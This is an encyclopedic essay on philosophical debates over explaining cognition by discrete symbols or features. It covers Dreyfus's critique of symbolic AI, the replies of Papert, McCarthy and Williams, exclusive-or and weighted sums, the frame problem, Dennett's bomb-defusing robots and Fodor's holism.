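# Philosophical objections to explaining cognition by discrete symbols or features

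## What does it mean to explain thinking by symbols or features?

The standard way to explain thinking in cognitive science and artificial intelligence is to divide it into separate internal elements, give each element a meaning, and state the rules by which the elements combine. For example, to explain how a chess player responds when a knight attacks the queen, one posits an element for the knight, one for the queen and one for the relation of attacking, and then a rule that leads from this arrangement to a move. Most authors call such elements symbols or features. From the 1960s on, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thinking cannot be divided in this way, and psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers of embodied cognition later raised related objections. Others have defended this kind of explanation, both for the rule-based programs of Dreyfus's day and, more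 recently, for research that looks for features inside language models.

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses in dealing with that thing. A symbol is a discrete internal token that stands for something and that rules manipulate by its form alone. For example, a program that manipulates the token KNIGHT responds to the token's spelling or memory address, not to knights. A feature is a property of a thing or situation, such as being red or having wings, that a system represents separately and uses in processing. When symbols represent features, each feature is either present or absent. Features can be harder to separate in a neural network, a program of many simple units whose connection strengths change with training. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, discussed a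 network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched features that people use, such as nationality, but the Dreyfuses observed that the activity of such a unit also varied with the presence or absence of other features.

Someone who explains thinking by symbols or features may be making any of five claims about the elements, and the debate often runs them together:

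1. They are discrete. Each is a definite item, present or absent, with no intermediate degrees.
2. They are context-free. Each has the same meaning and the same role whatever else is present.
3. They are independent. Each can vary, and makes its contribution, without regard to the others.
4. They are explicit. An identifiable internal item carries the information.
5. They are sufficient. Such elements and their rules account for all of cognition.

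One can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. A thermometer reading means the same in every room, so it is context-free, but it varies continuously. A till that stores the sales tax rate as a number represents the rate explicitly, while an old mechanical till whose gears add a fifth to every total represents it only tacitly, in how it is disposed to behave. And a psychologist might accept the first four claims for mental arithmetic but doubt that anything similar happens in riding a bicycle. An objection therefore has to specify which claim it disputes. Evidence that brain cells respond in degrees counts against discreteness but not against the other claims. Holism, the view that a part has its meaning or role only within the whole it belongs to, is primarily a denial that the elements are context-free.

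### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Two founders of artificial intelligence research, Newell and Simon, gave the classic statement of the symbolic view in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They define symbols as physical patterns that can occur as components of larger patterns, called expressions. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. A symbol can designate any expression, regardless of the symbol's shape. Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary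 and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

By "sufficient" Newell and Simon mean that a large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. A program that plays decent chess bears on sufficiency but is little evidence of how people play. For evidence of necessity they turned to psychology, where researchers had asked people to think aloud while solving problems and had built programs to match their reasoning. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, an early program of this kind, came from transcripts of these sessions. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of any rival theory as specific as a program as evidence for their view. This evidence would hold only until a rival appeared, and by 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus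 could point to the revival of neural networks.

Newell and Simon insisted that their physical symbol system hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which biologists used to decide what kind of cause to look for and kept after finding that many diseases aren't caused by germs. The hypothesis is somewhat easier to refute than this comparison suggests, because a single intelligent system without symbols would disprove its claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence.

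How much the hypothesis claims depends on what counts as a symbol. According to the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out that if the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory are symbols, the hypothesis claims little more than that a digital machine can produce intelligence. Newell and Simon meant something stronger. They regarded the marks on the tape of Alan Turing's abstract computer as inert data, and held that symbols that designate things arrived in 1956 with list processing, a technique in which one item in memory holds the address of another. Their hypothesis thus commits them to discrete, explicit elements and to sufficiency, but not to independence, because a process may take many symbols into account at once. It is less clear whether the hypothesis requires context-free elements, since the definition of designation leaves open whether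 a token must designate the same thing on every occasion. Dreyfus and Dreyfus nevertheless ascribe a search for "context-free elements" to the whole tradition, and the practice of the time partly supports this. Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the best-known early language programs, described his aim as finding the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge.

Newell and Simon traced their idea to the formal logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace it further back, to the seventeenth century and the work of Descartes, Hobbes, who held that reasoning is reckoning, and above all Leibniz. According to Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation, 2012), Leibniz was about eighteen when he planned an "alphabet of human thoughts". Every idea would decompose into a small number of primitive, undefinable ideas, and anyone with a complete list of these could generate all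 the others by combining them. His model was the factoring of whole numbers. Eco's *Characteristica and Calculus* gives an example from a later work of Leibniz, in which "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, so man, the rational animal, is 6. Just as 210 has only one set of prime factors (2, 3, 5 and 7), a complex concept would have only one final analysis, and any two definitions of it would reduce to the same list. A concept's predicates are its simple parts and all their combinations, so a concept with k simple parts has 2^k − 1 predicates. A concept with four parts therefore has 15, though Leibniz miscalculated the number as 65.

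Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the idea its purest form in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), which, with Russell's lectures, is the chief text of the doctrine Russell named logical atomism. An elementary proposition asserts that a single atomic fact exists, and the truth of every other proposition depends only on which elementary propositions are true. "Atomic facts are independent of one another", Wittgenstein wrote, so no elementary proposition contradicts or implies another, and n atomic facts may exist or fail to exist in 2^n combinations. He had trouble saying what the atoms were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) recounts that his pupil Norman Malcolm later asked whether he had had any example of a simple object in mind. Wittgenstein answered that he had thought of himself as a logician, and that finding examples was not a logician's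 task. Colours were a further difficulty. A point in the visual field cannot be red and blue at once, so "this is red" and "this is blue" contradict each other, yet both look as elementary as any proposition could. In 1929 he gave up the independence of elementary propositions, though for a time he still believed in analysis. His later and more radical attack on the notion of simple parts became a starting point for Dreyfus.

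### Weighted sums and exclusive-or

Suppose a woman looking for a flat describes each one by yes/no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: a for a balcony, b for a lift, r for a busy road outside. She gives each answer a weight and adds them up:

score = 2a + b − 3r

A flat with a balcony and a lift on a quiet street scores 3, while one with a balcony but no lift on a busy road scores −1. All five claims hold within this small task: the answers are discrete, "balcony" means the same thing each time, a balcony is worth two points in every flat, the list is written down, and the score depends on nothing else.

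In real preferences, the value of one feature usually depends on others. A balcony, for example, may be worth nothing if it is over a busy road. In the extreme case, a feature helps in one setting and harms in another. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a familiar example. Let x1 be 1 when the lower switch is up and x2 be 1 when the upper switch is up. The light is on (y = 1) when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

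| x1 | x2 | x1·x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Raising the lower switch changes y by 1 − 2·x2, which is +1 when the upper switch is down and −1 when it is up. In both cases, x1 still means that the lower switch is up.

No weights on x1 and x2 alone can reproduce this table. In any sum of the form w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2, the scores of the two rows where the switches agree add up to 2·w0 + w1 + w2, and so do the scores of the two rows where they differ. A cut-off with both "off" rows below it and both "on" rows above it would require the "on" rows to have a larger total, so no such cut-off exists. Simple neural networks, whose inputs connect directly to outputs, have the same limitation. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) notes that such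 networks map similar inputs to similar outputs. In this table, any two inputs that differ in one place need opposite outputs.

The remedy is to add a feature c for "both switches are up", the conjunction of x1 and x2. Then y = x1 + x2 − 2c, and the score is a weighted sum again. Wittgenstein's atomism already allowed for exclusive-or, since he lists "p or q, but not both" among the ways to build a proposition out of two others. His atoms were independent in that any combination of them could occur, and this still holds under exclusive-or because both switches move freely. But the other half of independence fails, because each element no longer makes a fixed contribution. Adding c restores fixed contributions, but c is not free to vary. It cannot be 1 while x1 is 0, much as a point cannot be red while it is blue.

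The trick works in general. *FourierSAT* (2019), a paper on solving logical constraints, includes a theorem that every function of n two-valued variables equals exactly one weighted sum of products of those variables, with at most 2^n terms, one for each subset. The theorem uses the values +1 and −1. With 1 and 0, the products are conjunctions and the maximum number of terms is the same, with the empty subset supplying a constant. So any dependence of one yes/no feature on others can be written exactly as a weighted sum over a longer list of features.

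The longer list can grow quickly, because k features have up to 2^k combinations. Ten features have 1,024, and thirty have 1,073,741,824. Many functions need far fewer. If thirty features interact only in pairs, there are 435 pairs to consider. The number also depends on which operations the system has. Parity, for example, extends exclusive-or to many inputs, and tells us whether an odd number of dots in a display are on. Writing it as a weighted sum of conjunctions requires every conjunction of the dots. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that the simplest neural networks could not compute parity without "absurdly large numbers of predicates", a phrase Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote from later researchers. Yet a program that checks the dots one by one, and flips a stored bit whenever a dot is on, computes parity for thirty dots in thirty steps. If the inputs are written as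 +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, parity is the product of all the inputs.

So a critic cannot refute explanation by elements just by showing that a feature's effect depends on context, since a formal system can handle that. The critic could instead argue that in everyday life so many features interact, and so irregularly, that no brain or machine could store the combinations, learn them or search through them in time, and that no shortcut like the one for parity exists. James Lighthill, who reviewed artificial intelligence research in the early 1970s, blamed such a "combinatorial explosion" for much of the field's disappointing record. Whether this argument holds is partly an empirical matter, and a more efficient method could refute it.

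A critic can instead argue that no set of elements would be enough, however large. The theorem applies only to a fixed list of variables. If what counts as a busy road differs with the person and the purpose, as it may between a parent with a pram and a shopkeeper who wants passing trade, then r has no settled meaning, and neither does any conjunction that contains it. A defender will reply that the list was too coarse, and will replace "busy" with traffic volume, speed and the tenant's purposes. The critic then has to show that these finer elements also depend on context, and that any further refinement would too.

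## Why did Dreyfus deny that the everyday world divides into context-free elements?

In the early 1960s, Hubert Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brey (2001) recounts that Dreyfus's students told him the computer had made those theories obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory would soon build a machine that could know and perceive. The RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Simon had worked, then hired him to assess their programme. His report, "Alchemy and AI" (1965), compared artificial intelligence researchers to alchemists who had produced many beautifully coloured solutions but no gold. In a 1972 book, and again with his brother Stuart in 1988, he traced the field's trouble to the belief that everyday life consists of elements a program could list.

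### Four assumptions

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to people who expected digital computers to think:

1. The biological assumption: the brain processes information in discrete operations, with something like on/off switches.
2. The psychological assumption: the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. The epistemological assumption: it is possible to formalize all knowledge, so a machine could produce intelligent behaviour by rules whether or not people follow those rules.
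4. The ontological assumption: everything in the world that matters to intelligent behaviour consists of facts that are independent of one another and determinate in every situation.

A researcher can give up the biological assumption without losing much. The switches in a computer also pass through intermediate voltages, which have no effect on the program. Giving up the psychological assumption means giving up a theory of the human mind, but a machine doesn't have to solve problems as people do. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* attributes this position to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books in 1973, offered the analogy that differential equations describe how the planets move, even though the planets don't solve equations.

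The ontological assumption is harder to give up. A program that deals with a child's birthday party needs tokens that each stand for some fact about the party. If the party doesn't divide into facts that stay the same across situations, the tokens have nothing to stand for, and the epistemological assumption fails too. Dreyfus could therefore concede almost anything about neurons or psychology and still object. He accepted that people are physical systems and that physics describes them. He denied only that the everyday world of chairs, promises and parties divides into context-free elements.

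### The argument in steps

Dreyfus did not number his premises, but his writings from 1965 to 1988 support this reconstruction:

1. People pick out the elements of an everyday situation for some purpose, and a different purpose would yield different elements.
2. A purpose makes sense only within a background of shared practices, equipment and roles.
3. This background is know-how, not a set of facts or beliefs.
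4. Therefore no stock of purpose-free elements, however large, can rebuild the background or the everyday understanding that depends on it.

Dreyfus relied on Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) for the first premise. Wittgenstein denies there that one can speak absolutely of the simple parts of a chair. A removal man, a joiner and a chemist would each list different parts for the same chair. The removal man would list a seat and a detachable back, the joiner a dozen pieces of wood and the joints between them, and the chemist cellulose, glue and varnish. Each list suits the work of the person who made it, and none gives the real parts any more than the others do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that looking for purpose-free elements removes the organization that makes experience useful in coping with everyday problems.

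Dreyfus gave another example in a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books. To understand "The book is in the pen", a reader must know that books are too big for fountain pens and small enough for playpens. Yet in a James Bond film the book might well be in the fountain pen. He concluded that the situation determines which facts are relevant, what they signify and perhaps even what counts as a fact. The example supports only the first two conclusions. A defender of fixed elements can accept both, since the size of a book may favor one reading in a nursery and another in a spy film, just as the effect of either switch on the staircase depends on the other. The chair example better supports the third conclusion, because there the list of elements itself changes.

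The second premise comes from Martin Heidegger's account of equipment in *Being and Time* (1927). A carpenter at work first encounters a hammer as something for driving nails, to fasten boards, to build a house for someone to live in, rather than as an object with a weight, a shape and a steel head. Without nails, boards, houses and carpenters, nothing could be a hammer. Heidegger granted that one could treat this context formally, as a system of relations, but thought its content would resist mathematical treatment. On Dreyfus's reading, if a diagram joins "hammer" and "nail" with an arrow marked "for driving", the arrow means something only to a person who already knows what it is to use a tool.

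Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, would have rejected the third premise. He held that the background is a very complex system of beliefs, each true or false, and that a sufficiently detached thinker could make them all explicit. In his account, a person's grasp of any type of object contains a rule that specifies the features an object must have to remain one of that type, and leaves room for others that the person may expect but that could turn out differently.

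Minsky proposed something similar in 1973 under the name of frames. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold whatever is always true of the situation. Lower down are slots for the details of the particular case, normally filled in advance with default values. A party frame might have a fixed entry for the child whose birthday it is and a slot for food that contains "cake" until someone reports otherwise. Both Husserl's rules and Minsky's frames are structures of features, with expectations added to supply the context. (How a program would select the right frame is a separate problem, which belongs to the next section.)

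Husserl spent twenty-five years trying to spell out these structures. He found that he had to include more and more of a person's common sense, and at seventy-five he called his project an "infinite task". Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw signs of the same problem in Minsky's paper, where he said that even a minimal common-sense system must know something about cause and effect, time, purpose, place and process. This parallel is weak support for the third premise, because a list can be too long for one philosopher to finish and still be the right kind of account. Lexicographers never finish listing definitions, for example, but nobody concludes from this that words have none.

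Dreyfus and Dreyfus support this denial more directly with an alternative account of common sense. They use "know-how" to mean knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases, not following procedures too fast to notice. A child who plays with water, sand and bricks every day for several years may learn to tell typical liquids from typical solids and to respond to each in typical ways. The Dreyfuses say that when researchers try to write down this everyday physics, either the reader needs more common sense to understand the rules, or the formulas become too complicated to be plausibly in a child's mind.

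Even if the first three premises are true, Dreyfus needs the further premise that everyday life, unlike physics, has no theoretical structure to find. Dreyfus and Dreyfus observe that theoretical physicists also depend on background skills that may resist formalization, yet the laws physicists use to describe their subject never mention those skills. Mass and charge are context-free elements, although people picked them out for a purpose and needed much practice to measure them. So a domain can have a theory even if people can only access it through know-how. The 1988 article says only that the further premise "just may be" true of common-sense physics, and that caution suits what the brothers had shown. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied*, was sympathetic to Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but objected that he divides formal from informal knowledge in the wrong way. Physics suggests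 why the division is wrong, since the same activity can be both formal and informal.

### Microworlds

The best evidence for the missing premise came from AI research. From about 1965 to 1975, Minsky and Papert's group at MIT built programs for "microworlds", small domains in which the programmer could state every relevant fact. Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out commands, given in a restricted form of English, about a simulated set of blocks. Other programs solved the geometric analogy problems found in intelligence tests (Thomas Evans), analysed scenes (David Waltz) and learned concepts from examples (Patrick Winston). The researchers hoped to make these domains gradually more realistic and then combine them until they approached the real world.

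Dreyfus and Dreyfus answer with Heidegger's distinction between a universe and a world. A universe is a set of interrelated facts, which one can describe piece by piece. A world, as in "the business world" or "the world of the theatre", is an organized body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. Such worlds are elaborations of everyday life, not components of it in the way that planets are components of the solar system. Someone who buys a theatre ticket already knows about paying, queueing, keeping an appointment and watching a person pretend to be somebody else. A program with separate modules for tickets and seats would lack this knowledge, and joining the modules would not supply it.

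Eugene Charniak's attempt to write a program that could understand children's stories fits this account. He limited himself to one episode of one story, but that episode involved owning, giving and wanting. Dreyfus reported in 1974 that it had so far proved impossible to program, although it looks easier than conversing about stacks of blocks. Frames, and the similar "scripts" of Roger Schank, had not solved the problem by 1988 either. Winograd lost faith in the research programme and began to teach Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

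AI researchers mostly did not respond to Dreyfus's philosophical argument. In a history published in 1983, Newell correctly stated Dreyfus's central objection, that any analysis of the context of human action into discrete elements will fail. He called it "a nonissue as far as AI is concerned" and added that the published replies had "simply not engaged this issue". Newell, one of the objection's main targets, was not conceding the point, but he acknowledged that nobody had answered it, although Dreyfus had been making it for almost twenty years.

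### Papert's charges

The fiercest early reply was a draft memo by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). It accused Dreyfus of almost always getting his facts wrong and of treating his own failure to imagine a program as proof that none could exist. Some of the factual charges are hard to dispute. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. With only five legal moves at each turn, that makes 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Dreyfus had also said that chess programs could not play even amateur chess, and Papert then arranged a game in which Richard Greenblatt's program soundly beat Dreyfus.

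Errors like these damage the 1965 report, in which Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into those that digital computers could handle and those they could not. If he misjudged checkers and chess, where the facts were easy to check, his classification of other activities deserves little trust. But none of the four steps above depends on how deeply a program can search a game tree. Board games are easy to divide into context-free elements, since only the colour and position of the pieces matter, and properties such as temperature are irrelevant.

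Papert's logical criticisms address the argument more directly. In 1965 Dreyfus claimed that a computer could not use context to settle the meanings of words. He argued that each word helps to fix the meaning of the context, so every word's meaning would have to be settled before any word's could be, which is circular. Papert replied that by this reasoning nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since each unknown depends on the other, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. Dreyfus saw a similar circle in defining "danger" in chess, because the definition would have to mention other pieces in danger. Programmers often write such recursive definitions, and they work as long as the chain of references ends.

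This refutes the argument from circularity but not Dreyfus's later argument. Anyone who solves a pair of equations starts with a complete list of the unknowns and the values they can take, and by the 1970s Dreyfus was arguing that the situation helps determine what belongs on that list.

Papert also accused Dreyfus of holding machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had argued that a horse-betting program would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person if it left out factors such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. Papert answered that any human gambler also leaves things out and will sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. He was right that occasional failure proves nothing. A useful comparison would measure how often people and programs notice the quarrel when it matters.

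### McCarthy's formal contexts

McCarthy took the problem of context more seriously than Papert did. In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) admitted that the facts in existing programs were too specialized for a general database of common sense. He hoped to improve matters with non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a previously justified conclusion. He was also working on formulas of the form holds(p, c), where p is a proposition and c is a context, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories or a particular conversation. The system would never treat its description of a context as complete. Axioms would relate specialized contexts to general ones, so that what holds in one carries over to the other unless other information contradicts it.

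McCarthy's worked example takes up "ambiguity tolerance", which Dreyfus had claimed only human beings have. Suppose an expert system that advises prosecutors contains a law against attempting to bribe a public official. Twenty years later, a defendant offers $5,000 to a man he believes is the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles, but the governor never signed the man's commission. The law's authors never considered whether it is enough that the defendant believed he was bribing an official. McCarthy would have the system assume that the law is unambiguous in each case unless someone exhibits an ambiguity. The programmer can then enter the law without foreseeing this problem.

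The proposal shows that a symbolic theory need not treat its elements as context-free, because they can remain discrete and explicit while their truth varies with a stated context. That weakens Dreyfus's objection to the tradition as a whole. But in the bribery case, McCarthy's rule applies only after a lawyer has noticed that the unsigned commission matters. McCarthy also acknowledged that this work was undeveloped, and offered it as a counter-intuition to critics whose supposed proofs, he thought, were themselves appeals to intuition.

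McCarthy made a further point, against the third premise, in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986). People constantly combine information from different sources. Sherlock Holmes knew that a dog did not bark and that the horse trainer was its master, and he inferred that the trainer had stolen the horse. It is unclear how anyone could do this if people learn each skill separately, as a set of responses to typical situations. McCarthy also asked how a "typical" case differs from the generality one expects of a theory. The Holmes example shows that everyday understanding involves more than know-how as the brothers describe it. It doesn't show that the whole background is made of facts, and Dreyfus could say that only someone familiar with dogs would find the silence odd.

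### A theory of know-how from the outside

Williams asked why science should be unable to explain the background, even if it is know-how. Dreyfus had argued that rules need interpretation, that rules for interpreting them would need interpretation too, and that this regress ends only in human practice, in the ways people simply "go on". Williams agreed that there are such facts about human practice, but saw no reason to think them inexplicable. Until Dreyfus showed that they were, Williams argued, it remained unclear why someone could not model them, or some weaker but adequate version of them, in a machine.

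Dreyfus's own concessions strengthen this objection. He allowed that people might one day build an artificial organism from components sufficiently like those of a human being. Williams replied that if engineers understood such an organism well enough to build it, they would know how its structure produces its behaviour. Dreyfus also acknowledged that a digital computer can simulate an analogue system to any precision, given a sufficiently exact description. The elements of such a simulation would be context-free physical quantities, and none of them would represent an everyday object such as a chair.

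The philosopher John Haugeland, in the same exchange of letters as Dreyfus, questioned the step from "we can make it" to "we understand its structure". Cell walls divide the brain into neurons, but it doesn't follow that neurons or any other lumps of brain are functional components with specifiable operations. The parts might blend into one another, and such a system might be impossible to simulate digitally, even in principle. Williams agreed that it would be rash to rule this out. But Haugeland offered no evidence for it, and whether the brain has separable components is a question for neuroscience.

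Papert imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks while observers try to state its criterion in terms of edges, faces and positions. They find good approximations, but perhaps never an exact rule. The instructions inside move numbers between memory locations, and none of them tests whether six edges are visible. Papert concluded that failing to formalize a criterion doesn't show that no program embodies it. But this concedes something to Dreyfus, because the machine is entirely formal and yet an explanation in terms of everyday features is only roughly true. This suggests it is better to separate explanations of that kind from the possibility of a thinking machine, since Dreyfus's argument is much stronger against the explanations. Dreyfus came close to separating the two himself in his later discussion of trained networks, covered below.

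Williams and Dreyfus also disagreed about whether intelligence comes in parts. Williams suggested studying fragments of human intelligence, and simpler animals, before concluding that intelligence requires a whole human way of life. Dreyfus replied that "intelligence is not a piecemeal affair": a program that answers questions about blocks but has no concept of giving or needing has not made a start on human understanding. This reply ignored the simpler animals, as Williams pointed out in his rejoinder. A rat finds its way home without sharing a culture of theatre and business, so the unity of human culture is no reason to think that the rat's abilities can't be analysed.

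### Experience and mechanism

The most common objection to Dreyfus is that how thinking seems to the thinker doesn't settle what mechanism produces it. Papert noted that he sees no sign of his retina's discrete mosaic when he looks at a clear blue sky. McCarthy said that people observe their own brain processes only very partially, so recognizing a similarity could involve sub-processes even if it feels like a single act. Williams applied the point to "zeroing in", Dreyfus's term for the way a chess player's attention settles on a promising area of the board. If zeroing in means finding what is essential to a problem, it is just part of solving the problem, and Dreyfus has not shown that machines can't do it. If it means the experience of the position rearranging itself, a machine may well find the move without that experience.

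In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that a machine scanning the figure point by point would perceive the lines as equal. Papert replied that certain existing programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction, because a program must examine the space around a line to identify it, and the arrowheads can affect what it finds there. The cause in people may be different, but the example shows that a discrete process can produce the kind of effect Dreyfus thought it could not.

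The objection counts more against some premises than others. The claim that a removal man and a chemist divide a chair differently concerns what it takes to specify an element, and remains true whatever happens in their heads. The claim about equipment concerns social practices, which anyone can observe. The third premise, that the background has no representational content, is more vulnerable because much of its support is that people at work are not aware of any. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that the carpenter's skill "need not be represented in the mind", which is weaker than saying that it isn't. The weaker claim is reasonable, but a representational theory of the same skill could still be true.

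The same objection also counts against some of Dreyfus's opponents, including Newell and Simon, who had relied on transcripts of people thinking aloud. If experience is a poor guide to mechanism, then reports of step-by-step reasoning are weak evidence for symbols, just as reports of sudden insight are weak evidence against them.

### What the failures prove

McCarthy granted in 1986 that the problem of common-sense knowledge was unsolved, but said that this didn't prove it unsolvable. McCarthy was right about this, and Dreyfus didn't claim otherwise. He argued that the problem dated from the 1950s, that formal non-monotonic reasoning had arrived only in the late 1970s, and that science takes a long time. In his 1974 letter, Dreyfus denied that he was offering a proof of impossibility, and Williams apologized for not having made that clear. Williams also noted, fairly, that some passages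 in Dreyfus's book read as if he were claiming impossibility.

Dreyfus instead offered an explanation of where programs succeeded and failed. They succeeded where a few clearly specified facts were relevant, as in checkers or the blocks world, and failed where the problem allowed no such restriction, as in translation or children's stories. This is better than counting failures because it predicts where they should occur. But Papert explained the same pattern differently. He thought that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge, and that the experiments of the 1960s were tiny, often the work of one programmer with limited access to one machine. On that view, too, blocks should be easy and stories hard, because stories require more knowledge. As programmers add facts, performance should improve roughly in step with the knowledge supplied if Papert was right, whereas if Dreyfus was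 right, each new fact should create the further problem of determining when it applies.

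## How can a system of separate facts find the ones that matter?

While describing actions in formal logic in 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a small, precise version of the problem of determining when a fact applies. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the call would go through until they added the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Similarly, if a program is given only the facts that painting a box changes its colour and that moving it changes its position, it cannot infer that moving the box leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer has to state this separately, in what is called a frame axiom. The frame problem was originally the problem of how to avoid writing an enormous number of frame axioms.

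### The logical problem and its solution

Suppose a program deals with 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can change. For each pair of an action and a fact, it may need one statement that the fact stays true if it was true before, and another that it stays false if it was false. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the total at roughly 2 × A × F for A actions and F facts, or 200,000 statements here. Almost all are trivial, such as the statement that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new prime minister of Canada. McCarthy wrote in a memo, *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), that it is neither feasible nor plausible to suppose that every account of an event lists everything the event leaves unchanged.

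One proposed solution is to assume by default that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. The non-monotonic logics that McCarthy and others developed can express it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, they had difficulty with a simple scenario known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred. A logic that only minimizes exceptions to the default allows a version in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives, because that version contains no more exceptions than the one in which he dies.

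The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, proposed a solution that stays within classical logic. Brachman and Levesque explain it with the example of broken objects. The programmer lists everything that can break an object and everything that can mend it, and assumes that both lists are complete. A single statement, called a successor state axiom, then covers every action. An object is broken after an action if and only if:

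- the action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile; or
- the action was a bomb exploding next to it; or
- it was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

For any fact F, the axiom has the form

F after the action ↔ P or (F before the action and not N)

where P is the condition under which the action makes F true, and N the condition under which it makes F false. If neither condition holds, F keeps whatever value it had. This takes care of opening doors and electing prime ministers without mentioning them.

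The program now needs 1,000 successor state axioms, one for each fact, and 100 axioms that state when each action is possible. It also needs statements that actions with different names are distinct, which a computer can generate. The successor state axioms are fairly short, because each mentions only the actions that affect its fact. If five actions affect each fact, the programmer describes 5,000 effects instead of 200,000 non-effects.

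Reiter's subtitle calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)". It requires actions with certain effects, facts that relatively few actions affect, and above all complete lists. Within those limits, it solves the problem of stating concisely what stays the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as more or less solved. But even complete and concise axioms don't determine which of their countless consequences a program should work out.

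### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), illustrated this wider problem with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but doesn't realize that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb. Reiter's method could have helped if the programmer had thought to include the rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it.

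The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. Their last robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

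Dennett concludes that a robot must be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and that it cannot choose what to ignore by examining everything first. Minsky had pointed out that adding axioms to a purely logical system won't achieve this. Axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add new ones about their irrelevance. Knowing more about the world would not be enough either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon and 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room. It would still have to find the first probability among all the others.

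Dreyfus had not mentioned the frame problem in 1972, but Dennett thought that many of his complaints were close to it. But Dennett denied that it was a problem only for artificial intelligence. When he makes himself a midnight snack, he doesn't think about whether mayonnaise dissolves knives. Yet he would act differently if someone told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive. Such information must therefore be able to affect what he does, and quickly, whether or not he is aware of it. Anyone who believes that physical processes explain behaviour, including critics of symbols such as Dreyfus, must explain how this happens.

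### Fodor's holism about belief

Jerry Fodor was a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation over symbols, but he doubted that anyone knew how such computation could revise beliefs. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that anything a person knows may be relevant to a new question. A detective may break an alibi with a fact about tides, for example, though nobody could have listed tides in advance as relevant to the murder. Fodor also argued that belief revision depends on the structure of the whole belief system. Suppose a physicist gets a strange reading and must decide whether the instrument is broken or she has found a new particle. Which explanation is simpler depends on how many other beliefs she would have to give up to accept it. She can't tell this from the form of the sentence "the instrument is broken", because the sentence is spelled the same whether accepting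 it means giving up one other belief or a thousand.

In 1983, Fodor wrote that if "a Dreyfus, for example" asked why a digital computer should be able to do such things, "the answering silence would be deafening". Dreyfus (2007) quotes this passage in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. Fodor returned to the argument in 2000 and did not think anyone had answered it.

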